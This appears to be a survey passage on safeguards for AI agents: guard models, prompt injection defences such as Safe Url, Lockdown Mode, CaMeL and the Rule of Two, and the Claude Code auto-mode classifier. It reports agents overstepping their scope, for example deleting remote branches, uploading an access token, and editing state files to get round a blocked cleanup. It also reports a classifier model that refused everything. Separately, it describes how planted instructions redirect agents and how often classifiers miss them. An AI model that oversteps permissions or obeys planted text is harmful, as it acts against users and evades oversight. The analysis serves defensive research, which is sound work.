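Chat guards might fail on records of tool use because they don't understand the risks agents face, or because they can't read the records properly. In *TraceSafe*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) found signs of the second problem. They tested 13 general-purpose models and seven specialised guards on more than 1,000 records of agents partway through a task. The records covered 12 categories of risk, from security threats such as prompt injection and privacy leaks to ordinary faults such as invented information and mismatched interfaces.

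Models' performance as guards correlated strongly with their scores on tests of turning structured data into text (0.79, where 1 would be a perfect match), but hardly at all with their resistance to jailbreaks. This seems plausible, because refusing a harmful request and noticing a wrong value in somebody else's tool call are different skills. General-purpose models consistently beat the specialised guards, and a model's architecture mattered more than its size. Accuracy held up as the number of steps in a record grew, and even improved in later stages. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the guard having actual behaviour to judge rather than just descriptions of tools.

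A correlation across at most 20 models can't prove that skill with structured data causes better judgement, because the same models may be better at many things. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) come closer to a direct test. They rewrote each of 1,000 cases from public chat-safety datasets as a conversation, a record of one agent and a record of several agents working together. They then trained the smallest Qwen3Guard to treat all versions of a case alike. Its F1 on ATBench rose by about 57 points, while its average on ordinary prompts and answers hardly changed.

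The underlying cases came from chat, so much of the guard's weakness probably came from unfamiliarity with the format. The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of format, because the rewritten records also included kinds of failure specific to agents. Still, it suggests that developers can fix much of the weakness without collecting a huge new set of harmful cases.

Pham and colleagues also found that every public guard they tested had an average gap of more than 30 percentage points between its stated confidence and its actual accuracy in at least one unfamiliar format. This undermines the cascades described earlier, which send doubtful cases to a better check, because a guard that is confidently wrong about a tool call won't send it on.

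### Steps the agent leaves out

All of these tests look mainly for actions the agent should not have taken. In *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for safety steps the agent should have taken but didn't, which they call obligations. For instance, an agent may be allowed to use a secret key for its task but leave it where others can find it. In one real run, an agent added a "remember me" option to a web application and stopped once its tests passed. It never added the check that rejects expired sessions, so an old login would have kept working.

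Feng and colleagues examined programming runs in which the code worked as requested. Of the runs by GLM-5.3, 57% left an obligation unfulfilled and 30% contained a forbidden action. Another model, GPT-5.6-Sol, assigned these labels, so the exact shares are uncertain. For the main test, two software engineers reviewed 240 trajectories from real runs, half of which had nothing missing. The best of 14 existing models found 49% of the missing steps, and none produced the exact list more than 10% of the time. A guard trained for this task found 57.5% of the missing steps and produced the exact list 21.7% of the time.

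AgentDoG's list of failures includes inaction, so the idea isn't entirely new. The result shows a gap in any system that only checks tool calls, because a skipped step produces no call to check. That gap exists even if one considers a missing session check just a bug. The guard also has to run when the agent declares the task finished, using a clear definition of what a finished task should include.

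### Agreeing on what counts as harm

A guard's scores also depend on how the test defines each harm category. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, compared six definitions of common harm categories, ranging from short published ones to a long document of their own. For non-violent crime, different definitions led to different labels for 21% to 59% of the same conversations.

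Berlin and Swanda of Cisco propose two separate labels for each category, applied to the whole conversation. The intent label marks an attempt to cause or obtain harm, and the content label marks harmful material that appears in the conversation. If a user asks for a defamatory message about a coworker and the model refuses, only the intent label applies. If a user asks for a summary of a forum thread that turns out to contain harassment, only the content label applies. The operator of a public chatbot might act only on content, while a company's security team might want to know about repeated intent.

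For agents, the split helps keep the victim of a planted instruction from being treated as the attacker. But it doesn't cover an agent that moves payroll money to pay the plumber, because nobody intends harm and no harmful material appears. The action would need a separate label.

They also propose replacing one-paragraph definitions with long rulebooks that settle borderline cases, and having language models apply them. The harassment rulebook has more than 300 lines. When three people applied the rulebook for non-violent crime, they did not all agree on 30% of conversations, while three models from different companies did not all agree on only 8%. Agreement doesn't make the labels right, since models can share a bias, but it makes it easier to see when a disagreement comes from a gap in the rules.

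*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* objects more broadly to pasting rules into a model's instructions. In a community that governs itself, volunteers write the rules, argue over difficult cases and learn from applying them. If a model applies the rules instead, they lose that experience. They may also reword rules that the model misinterprets, or keep the instructions secret to make evasion harder, so members can no longer see what governs them. The community's instructions also rank below its developer's. The paper concludes that models should only assist people, because a model can't be held responsible for a decision and people must be able to contest it.

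Berlin and Swanda do let people decide what each category means, but those people work for the guard's supplier. The objection is therefore strong for a forum. It is weaker for a company's internal agent, because the employer already sets the rules and a detailed document might make them clearer. Even there, a bookkeeper whose legitimate payment is blocked needs a person who can overrule the guard.

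### From invented trajectories to real traffic

Invented trajectories let researchers cover rare harms and know the intended label in advance, but this also makes them unlike real work. The AgentDoG team automatically discarded about 48% of the trajectories it generated for training, including those that were incoherent or did not match their labels. It kept unsafe ones only if the agent's failure was clearly visible afterwards. Real incidents are often incomplete and ambiguous, and nobody knows in advance which step to examine.

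A bigger problem is that the safe examples in AgentDoG's design show an agent meeting a risk and handling it, whereas most office work contains no attack. AgentDoG flagged about 10% of these examples. Its false positive rate on routine invoices could be much lower, but ATBench doesn't measure it. Zheng and colleagues also acknowledge that their tests don't fully cover open-ended collections of tools, longer jobs, several agents working together or attackers who adapt to the guard.

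Sampling real traffic would help, but harm is so rare that finding enough of it takes a large sample. For each category they tested, Berlin and Swanda sampled 200 real ChatGPT conversations that existing software had classified as suspicious and 1,000 that it had classified as harmless, then weighted the results by each group's share of the traffic. This method estimates false alarms much better than a test set that is half attacks, but it is less reliable for misses. If one in 10,000 of the supposedly harmless conversations were harmful, a sample of 1,000 would contain none of them about 90% of the time.

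## Checking what agents read: prompt injection and ChatGPT's defences

Chat guards miss most instructions that third parties plant in tool results, and the models they protect can follow those instructions. A language model predicts its output from a single sequence of tokens that contains the developer's instructions, the user's request, and any web page or email a tool has fetched. Developers can mark which part is which and train the model to give the user's words more weight than a web page's, but nothing in the model reliably stops it from treating a sentence in an email as an instruction.

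SQL injection is a similar problem in older software. An attacker types a database command into a form field, and a carelessly written program runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately so that the database never runs the data as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent way to separate instructions from data, because they only predict the next token. David C calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that an attacker can trick into using powers the attacker lacks. The bookkeeper's agent fits this description, since it can pay invoices and the sender of an email cannot.

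David C concludes that developers can make prompt injection rarer and less damaging but may never eliminate it. If the remaining risk is too high for a system, a language model may be unsuitable for it.

### Why a filter would have to recognise a lie

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) argues against relying mainly on a filter that reads each page or email before the agent does and blocks planted instructions. Early attacks could be as simple as adding instructions for visiting AI agents to a Wikipedia article. The agents often obeyed because their training had not prepared them for such text. Newer models are harder to fool that way, so attackers have turned to social engineering, the kind of deception that fraudsters use on people.

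OpenAI's example is an attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers reported in 2025. An email that looked like ordinary office correspondence claimed that the assistant already had permission to send an employee's personal details to an outside system. The attack worked in 50% of tests, but OpenAI does not say how many it ran. The user's request also favoured the attacker, because it told ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source on a subject that the planted email covered. The 50% rate applies only to this combination of email and request, so it does not show how often ChatGPT fails in general.

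A real supplier and a fraudster posing as one could send the bookkeeper emails saying that their bank details have changed, identical except for the names and numbers. No filter could tell from the wording which email was honest. It would have to know the supplier's real account number, or be able to phone and ask. OpenAI says that spotting such an attack amounts to detecting a lie, "often without necessary context", and that filters usually miss fully developed attacks of this kind.

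The argument suits OpenAI because it makes a successful attack on ChatGPT look like an expected event rather than a defect. But David C, who has no chatbot to defend, reaches nearly the same view and advises developers to rely mainly on fixed limits outside the model.

### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. The employer knows that some customers will lie and that the worker will sometimes believe them, so it uses software to flag likely phishing emails and to cap refunds, which limits the loss when a lie works.

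OpenAI uses source-sink analysis, a method from traditional software security, to decide where ChatGPT needs such limits. A source is any way for an attacker to influence the system, such as a web page it reads. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party. An attack needs both, but an assistant that reads email can't avoid sources, so most of the controls restrict sinks.

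OpenAI says that most attacks on ChatGPT try to extract private information from a conversation, and that most of those it knows about fail because the model's training leads it to refuse, but it gives no figures. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to search automatically for new attacks on the Atlas browser's agent, so that the company can fix weaknesses before criminals find them. However, Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times.

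OpenAI built a check called Safe Url for cases where training fails. It is meant to stop agents from leaking data through web addresses. When an agent opens an address, the site's owner can see all of it, including any private details the agent has been tricked into adding. Loading an image from such an address is enough to leak them, and the user may not notice.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how the check works. A crawler with no access to users' conversations or accounts keeps a record of addresses it finds on the public web. When an agent is about to load an address automatically, the software checks whether that exact address is in the record. If it is, the agent loads it. If not, the software either tells the agent to try another way or warns the user, who sees what the link would transmit and decides whether to open it.

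Software can check whether an address was already public before the conversation, though it can't tell whether the page is honest. An address that was already public is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites but noted that a trusted site may forward visitors to an untrusted one, and that a strict list would produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them.

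Safe Url can have that second problem too, because many harmless links are new. An OpenAI help page gives the example of a link to a car search service that includes the user's home city, London. The user probably wants to share that, so the software has to request confirmation. Some website owners ask OpenAI not to catalogue their sites, and the software requests confirmation for every link to those sites.

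The security researcher Johann Rehberger reported this kind of leak to OpenAI in early 2023. The company added a first defence that December, Rehberger found ways round it, and the company released a stronger version around August 2025. *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, calls the current design a significant improvement but not a complete fix. Small amounts of information can still get out. The check also protects only products whose developers remember to use it, and OpenAI at first left it out of its Mac and iPhone apps.

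OpenAI also warns users before they turn on features that can expose them to an attack, though the warning doesn't stop one. Since February 2026, some features that connect to a network have carried the same "Elevated Risk" label in ChatGPT, Atlas and the coding agent Codex. In Codex, for instance, the label appears beside the setting that gives the agent internet access, with an explanation of what changes.

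### What Lockdown Mode switches off

Users who want a stricter limit can turn on Lockdown Mode. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it on 13 February for business, education and healthcare customers, and an update on 4 June extended it to personal accounts. OpenAI designed it for a small number of people at high risk, such as executives and security teams, and says most users don't need it. It works by fixed rules, so an attacker gains nothing by persuading the model. A help page, OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, lists the restrictions:

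| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only, so results may be old or missing |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web |
| Deep research | Off |
| Agent mode | Off |
| Canvas, a workspace for writing and code | Users can't let its code use the network |
| File downloads | ChatGPT can't download files to analyse |
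| Connected apps on personal accounts | No live access or changes that conflict with the protections |
| Connected apps in managed workspaces | Administrators choose which apps and actions to allow |

Users can still upload files and generate images, and the mode doesn't affect memory, the sharing of conversations or network access in Codex. It switches off other images because loading an image can send out data.

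All these restrictions act on the last stage of an attack, when information would leave. They don't stop ChatGPT from reading planted text in a stored web page or an uploaded file, and that text can still make an answer wrong. Information can also leak through apps that an administrator has allowed. OpenAI advises against letting even a trusted app make changes that an outsider might be able to see, since a comment on a shared document can reveal a secret just as a web address can.

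Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, thinks the mode "looks really good" because no AI system has to judge whether a request is safe. He also infers from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't give robust protection against a sufficiently determined thief. This inference is reasonable, and OpenAI admits in its announcement that the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address some network-related risks.

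### A support ticket, checked at each stage

Suppose a worker asks ChatGPT to summarise a support ticket, and ChatGPT can also see the customer's account record. The ticket describes a login fault, but further down somebody has planted text meant to make an assistant load an outside web address with the customer's phone number attached.

The ticket is the source, and loading the address is the sink. In most cases the model will probably treat the planted text as part of what it has to summarise. If it is deceived and requests the address, Safe Url finds no match, because the crawler has never encountered an address containing that number. ChatGPT then looks for another way to do the task, or shows the worker the number and asks whether to proceed. A worker who wanted only a summary has good reason to say no. In Lockdown Mode, the live request would never leave OpenAI's network, whatever the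 worker answered.

Now suppose the planted text says only that the company has already promised the customer a full refund. The agent's summary repeats this, and a manager pays the refund. The agent has opened no link and sent no private data, so Safe Url has nothing to check and Lockdown Mode makes no difference. Someone would have to compare the claim with the company's records to catch it.

OpenAI's August guide, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), discusses a similar agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring approval before it sends a reply limits one kind of damage, but by then the agent has already read the sensitive records and might disclose them by another permitted route. The guide therefore recommends restricting what the agent can read as well as what it can send. It also says untrusted content should never be enough by itself to authorise a consequential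 action, which would rule out a refund mentioned only in the ticket.

### What filters still catch

Most planted text on the web is far cruder than the office email. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, nearly all from an October 2025 copy of the public web, and confirmed about 15,400 injections on 11,700 pages. 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections, and 99% were simple instructions to the model to abandon its task. About 87% were invisible to human readers.

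Some 4,000 of these were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems and 3,000 to identify bots, rather than to attack users. About 1,500 tried to manipulate reputations. In roughly 80% of cases, the site's own operator had put the text there.

A filter for this sort of text takes little compute and rarely blocks legitimate pages. The search used a list of about 4,000 telltale phrases, which matched 20,350 pages in the public archive. Manual review confirmed injections on 9,676 of them, or about 48%. The other 10,700 or so were false positives, fewer than one in 100,000 of the 1.2 billion pages, which is about as low as the rate needs to be for something this rare. They included tutorials, documentation and news articles about prompt injection, so a filter that silently dropped every match would mainly inconvenience people who study the subject.

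The search can't show how many injections such a filter would miss. It found injections by their phrases, so it would have missed any without those phrases, which may partly explain the small number of templates. Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound. David C is wary of blocking known phrases because an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways. Even so, a filter that forces attackers to keep rewording gives the defender more failed attempts to notice, and David C recommends logging enough to spot them.

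In April 2026 Google published a scan of the same archive with similar findings: pranks, attempts to promote businesses, text meant to drive AI agents away, and a few crude attempts to steal data or delete files. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though Google gave no absolute numbers. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are now developing tools for these attacks.

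Both scans leave out most social media and all private email, and the attack in OpenAI's example arrived by email. They also count pages rather than how often agents read them, so a page that no agent visits, and that therefore does no harm, counts the same as a popular job advert that could affect thousands of recruiters.

Simple defences can work better than more elaborate filters. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested defences on agents that work through a computer's command line. With a chat-safety classifier in place, about 44% of attacks selected for their high success rate still succeeded. Adding defensive instructions to the agent's own prompt worked much better, cutting the average attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, although some models then did worse at their legitimate tasks. Even the lower rate is far too high for an agent that can make payments.

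### How often attacks succeed

The crude injections found on the web rarely work. Khodayari and colleagues gave 13 models web pages containing 100 of them and asked for a summary, presenting each page in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%), and commercial models such as GPT followed it in 5 of 800. The rate was highest, at 3.9%, for pages reduced to plain text, because stripping out the formatting also removes the signs that the words were hidden. In six runs the model warned about the injection but still obeyed it, so a system needs a check that stops attacks even when the model can recognise them.

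Attackers succeed more often when they can see a model's responses and adjust. The best evidence comes from a three-week public competition run by the security company Gray Swan with several AI companies and the British and American government institutes for AI security. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 272,000 attempts by 464 participants on 13 models. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, also gave no sign of it in its final message. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

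The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), one of the two institutes, emphasises in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that every model failed at least once. More capable models weren't reliably safer. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, but attacks that had beaten the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. One template, with small changes, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

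These rates are hard to translate into everyday risk. Participants could read the whole conversation before they planted their text, and they knew which action they had to cause. Real attackers usually know much less, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But a real attacker can send many emails. If each had an independent 0.5% chance of success, about 140 emails would give a 50% chance of at least one success. In practice the attempts aren't independent. No attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 24 of the 37 scenarios in the main competition, and more attempts might have failed there too.

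Nguyen and colleagues found a higher average rate, 19.6%, across 19 models, with individual models between 3.2% and 41.9%. Their agents could run any command, which gives an attacker more to exploit. The average also includes old and small models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it is a poor guide to the models that companies now use for serious work. Explicit refusals were rare, at 1% or less for every model. Agents that resisted generally carried on with their task, which is good for the user but leaves no alert for the security team.

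The models in the competition date from 2025, and there is some evidence of progress since. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed a collection of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach* test is the only known one with any success against Gemini 4 Carbon, a Google model from October 2026. The company sells AI security, so it has an obvious interest in saying this. If it is right, though, low attack success rates on older tests may mean only that models now resist those particular attacks. CAISI drew the same lesson from its earlier experiments, in which new attacks could still defeat systems that resisted the known ones.

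### Deciding permissions before the agent reads

Dziemian and colleagues conclude that better training won't be enough and call for designs that keep untrusted text away from an agent's decisions. The best known of these designs is CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It divides the work between two models. The planner receives only the user's request and writes a short program for the task. The reader processes the untrusted text but can't use tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.

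If the support worker asks for a summary of the ticket to be sent to Dana, a manager, the planner writes three steps: fetch the ticket, have the reader summarise it, and email Dana the result. It writes them before anyone opens the ticket, so planted text can't add a fourth. The text could still corrupt values that pass between the steps, such as the recipient's address if the program had to take it from the ticket. CaMeL therefore labels every value. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper on a later extension, explains that the label records where the value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels and allows or denies the call. It could let the summary go to Dana but refuse to send it to an address that came from the ticket.

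According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a widely used test of agents with tools, while completing about as many tasks. The planner still has to trust the descriptions of its tools, which an attacker could poison. The design also can't handle a request such as "do what the ticket asks", because the steps are in text the planner isn't allowed to see.

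Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are a harder case, since each click normally depends on what has just appeared. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write out in advance what to do for every screen it could foresee. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with five in AgentDojo. With leading commercial models, the system kept at most 57% of their normal performance. A false button on a page could still mislead the reader and send the agent down a branch that the planner had written for an innocent purpose, such as closing a cookie notice, so that the agent took planned steps in the wrong place.

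Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is much simpler to apply. Until somebody finds a reliable way to detect prompt injection, it says, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three properties should act only under supervision, usually with a person approving its actions. The ticket assistant has the first two, so it may write a summary for the worker but needs approval to send anything or issue a refund. An agent may also change its combination of properties partway through. For example, it could research on the open web first and then gain access to internal systems, as long as it permanently loses the ability to communicate.

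Willison's "lethal trifecta" is similar, but its third element is only a way to send stolen data out. Meta's version also covers changes an agent makes, so it applies to planted instructions to delete files, even if no data leaks. Meta concedes that an agent can follow the rule and still give a false answer, and that people may approve a warning without reading it. It also expects that some useful agents won't fit the rule, such as those that work in the background with nobody to ask.

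David C passes on a shorter rule from a discussion between Willison and another developer: when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. While reading the ticket, the assistant could then do only what the customer could. The rule is harder to apply to a task that mixes sources, as the bookkeeper's does. The plumber isn't allowed to make payments from the office account, so an agent that has read the plumber's email could no longer pay the bill. It would have to hand the payment to a person, or to software that accepts only account numbers already on file.

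## Checking actions before they run: Claude Code's auto mode

Asking a person to approve an action prevents harm only if the person reads the request. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, edits files and runs shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). It originally asked for permission before almost every change. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's engineering report *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97% by August, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop paying attention to what they approve.

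A high acceptance rate doesn't prove fatigue, because most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless. But users also take steps to avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. Without an automatic check, many developers would realistically have let the agent's actions run unchecked.

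Auto mode, which Anthropic released as a preview on 24 March 2026, has a classifier approve or block actions in the user's place. Anthropic tuned it mainly to catch overeager actions and honest mistakes, because its staff had recorded real examples of both. In one case an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and in another an agent tried to alter a database that a live service depends on. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), a set of 500 test scenarios built on harmless requests, distinguishes 24 types of overeager action.

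### Which actions reach the classifier

Claude Code sorts tool calls into three tiers. The first covers tools that can't change anything, such as file reading and text search, and any calls the user's own rules allow. The second covers edits to files inside the project folder, which run without a check because the developer can review and reverse them using version control, the software that stores a project's earlier states. The third tier, which goes to the classifier, covers everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

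Auto mode ignores any permission rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code to run. Otherwise, a rule someone wrote to avoid permission prompts would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of such rules will always be incomplete.

The second tier leaves a larger gap. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests for software operations work, with the target, scope or risk deliberately left unclear. Of the 253 resulting actions that changed something, 36.8% were edits inside the project, which the classifier never checked. When agents lacked the usual command for cleaning up old files, they often edited the files that recorded the system's state instead, which had much the same effect. Auto mode missed these edits because it was designed on the assumption that dangerous actions go through the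 shell.

### What the classifier reads

For each action in the third tier, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, including the one awaiting a decision. Anthropic removes the agent's own text, which might include arguments that a target is safe to delete or that the user has already agreed. It also removes all tool results, because planted instructions would appear in them. If a file contains instructions to send passwords to an outside address and the agent tries to follow them, the classifier can block the attempt without reading the file, because the user never asked the agent to send the passwords.

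When Anthropic also gave the classifier the agent's prose and the tool results, the classifier did worse on overeager actions, perhaps because a longer record is harder to read and the agent's account influenced the decision. When Anthropic withheld the user's messages as well as the prose and tool results, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

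The classifier doesn't see tool results, so if an agent cancels a job by its number, the classifier can't tell whether the number came from a search or the agent invented it. Anthropic has since restored some of the missing context by having software supply particular facts. For example, the classifier receives the current state of the project's files before a command that could discard unsaved work. Software also checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted before the agent uploads code.

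A separate check screens tool results before the agent reads them. If a web page or file seems to contain planted instructions, the software still passes the content to the agent but adds a warning to treat it as suspect and return to what the user asked for. To succeed, a prompt injection therefore has to get past this screen, redirect the agent despite any warning, and produce an action that the classifier accepts as something the user wanted.

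The classifier is a two-stage cascade, like the one that guards against weapons requests, except that the same model runs both stages. In the first stage, the model answers only yes or no and is told to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, it sees the same material again in the second stage and is told to reason carefully before deciding.

Agents can also delegate work to other agents, which can make an unauthorised task look authorised. A classifier checking the second agent would treat the first agent's instructions as the user's request. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, while the real user's words are still available. It checks the second agent's actions again when the work comes back, in case something that agent read has redirected it.

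### "Clean up old branches"

In one incident from Anthropic's log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work within a code project. Developers keep some branches on their own computers and share others on a remote server. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected those whose names matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them.

Under auto mode, the classifier would receive the user's request and the delete command, but not the list of branches or the agent's reasons for choosing them. Its rules treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. The user didn't mention the server and may have meant only the branches on their own machine, and the deletion would be hard to reverse. The classifier should therefore block the command, even though deleting branches is related to the request.

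The agent then receives the refusal as a tool result, with the reason and an instruction to find a safer way rather than work around the block. The agent could delete only local branches that the user has identified, or ask which remote ones to remove. If the user names them, the classifier's input then includes that answer, and the same command can pass. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user. If there is no one to ask, it ends the session.

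A block therefore usually delays the user by one retry, so some false alarms are tolerable. For actions such as sending secrets outside the company, Anthropic later added "hard denies", which the classifier is never meant to approve, whatever the user says in the conversation. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

### The first results

Anthropic's March report tested the classifier on real tool calls by its employees, on real overeager actions and on invented attempts at data exfiltration. The second stage removed most of the false alarms, but it also released some dangerous actions that the first had caught:

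| Test set | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | False positive rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented exfiltration attempts | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cleared about 95% of the harmless actions that the first had flagged, but also about 11% of the overeager ones. That is a good tradeoff for someone who would otherwise switch off every check, but Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode would be less safe for a developer who carefully reads each command.

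The 17% figure represents about nine misses out of 52 cases. For a random sample that small, the true miss rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. These cases also weren't chosen at random. The set includes only actions that an employee refused at the time or someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first stage, which probably makes the result look somewhat better than it would on new cases.

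The false positive rate was measured on far more data, although all of it came from Anthropic staff. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a post on Anthropic's product blog, reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a business software company, included at least one block. Vorwerck presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but the figure counts correct and mistaken blocks together.

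### Why consent is harder to judge than danger

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For instance, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed changes for colleagues to review), and the agent then overwrites the code's shared history, which the user never mentioned. In other cases, the classifier treated the user's approval of one action as approval for a similar one later. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version that fixed this without doing more harm elsewhere.

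To test auto mode, Ji and colleagues chose requests that left unclear what was permitted. They measured a miss rate of 81% across all the actions in their test (95% confidence interval 74% to 87%). Even among the 160 actions that reached the classifier, it missed 70.3% of those outside the permitted scope and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the others. These rates don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, which came from cases in ordinary work.

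In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 requests on a newer version of Claude Code in November. The classifier blocked 11 of 24 out-of-scope actions (46%) and 19 of 52 permitted ones (37%), a difference that could be due to chance. When they submitted the same 24 out-of-scope actions again, the classifier blocked 14 in one run and 8 in another, so a single run is weak evidence of how it treats any particular action.

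To avoid many of these "misses", the classifier would have had to guess a rule that nobody had stated. In Yang and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key lets the agent delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't say so. Across Claude Code and two other coding agents, 132 of 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor any earlier tool result. A person approving the command might know what they intended, but a classifier couldn't learn that from the conversation.

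Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating whose files the agent could touch, in which environment and for which part of the software. On the same recorded actions, Claude Code's misses fell from 16 of 24 (67%) to two (8%), and its wrong blocks fell from 42% to 2%. The limits also helped the agent choose the right actions. When it repeated the whole tasks with the limits in place, it proposed no out-of-scope actions, and the share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94%.

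This is the best available evidence that the main difficulty is judging what the user has consented to, rather than what is dangerous. It also overstates how much users could achieve by writing clearer requests, because Yang and colleagues took the added sentences from the answer key. A real user may not know which limits matter until the agent is about to cross one. A company could put standing limits in its settings, but somebody would have to keep them correct, and Yang and colleagues didn't test limits that were incomplete or wrong.

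A stronger model didn't solve the problem. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the classifier, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the model refused every request in the second stage and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, wrong blocks rose from 23 to 134.

The experiments also complicate the case for removing tool results. Yang and colleagues had nine models judge the same actions under a common procedure. With the original requests, adding tool results didn't reduce the overall miss rate, which went from 58% to 62%. When the requests stated their limits, adding tool results cut misses from 9% to 2%. The effect was much greater for jobs that an agent cancels by number, where 60% of out-of-scope cancellations got through without tool results and 4% with them. A classifier can do little to enforce a rule that the agent may cancel only Alex's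 jobs if it has no way to tell which jobs are Alex's. Yang and colleagues didn't include planted instructions in what the classifiers read, so their results don't show how much protection Anthropic would lose by including tool results.

### Commands that conceal their effects

The classifier also has to judge a command before anyone knows what it will do. Anthropic instructs it to consider the command's real effect rather than its wording. If an agent writes a script and runs it, the script is in the agent's tool calls, so the classifier can examine it. But the classifier never receives the contents of scripts that were already in the project and that the agent didn't write, even if the agent has read them.

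*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a standard command for deleting temporary build files and recompiling a program. A file in the project defines what the command deletes. The same user request and the same agent command can therefore delete only files that the computer can regenerate in one project, but the program's source code and its entire history in another.

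Wu and colleagues tested 102 tasks in which a tool secretly damaged a file, each paired with a harmless version. The dangerous tasks ended in harm 71.6% of the time without any approval system and 62.7% of the time with auto mode. Both the agent and the classifier ran on models from other companies, so 62.7% isn't the failure rate of the product Anthropic ships. The result does show a limit of the design, because even a better model would be reading the same text, which doesn't show what the hidden code does.

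Their alternative, Caper, first runs the command in a sandbox and records which files changed, which sensitive files the command read and whether it tried to use the network. A model compares this record with the user's request, and the system then keeps the changes or restores the earlier state. When Wu and colleagues replaced Claude Code's classifier with Caper, harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%, and Caper blocked 2% of the harmless twins. The method suits local files, which software can restore. It can't retract an email or a payment, so the sandbox has to block outside effects during the trial run, and the command may behave differently once it has real access. Wu and colleagues didn't test attackers who design a tool to run harmlessly in the trial.

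### People and the classifier on the same commands

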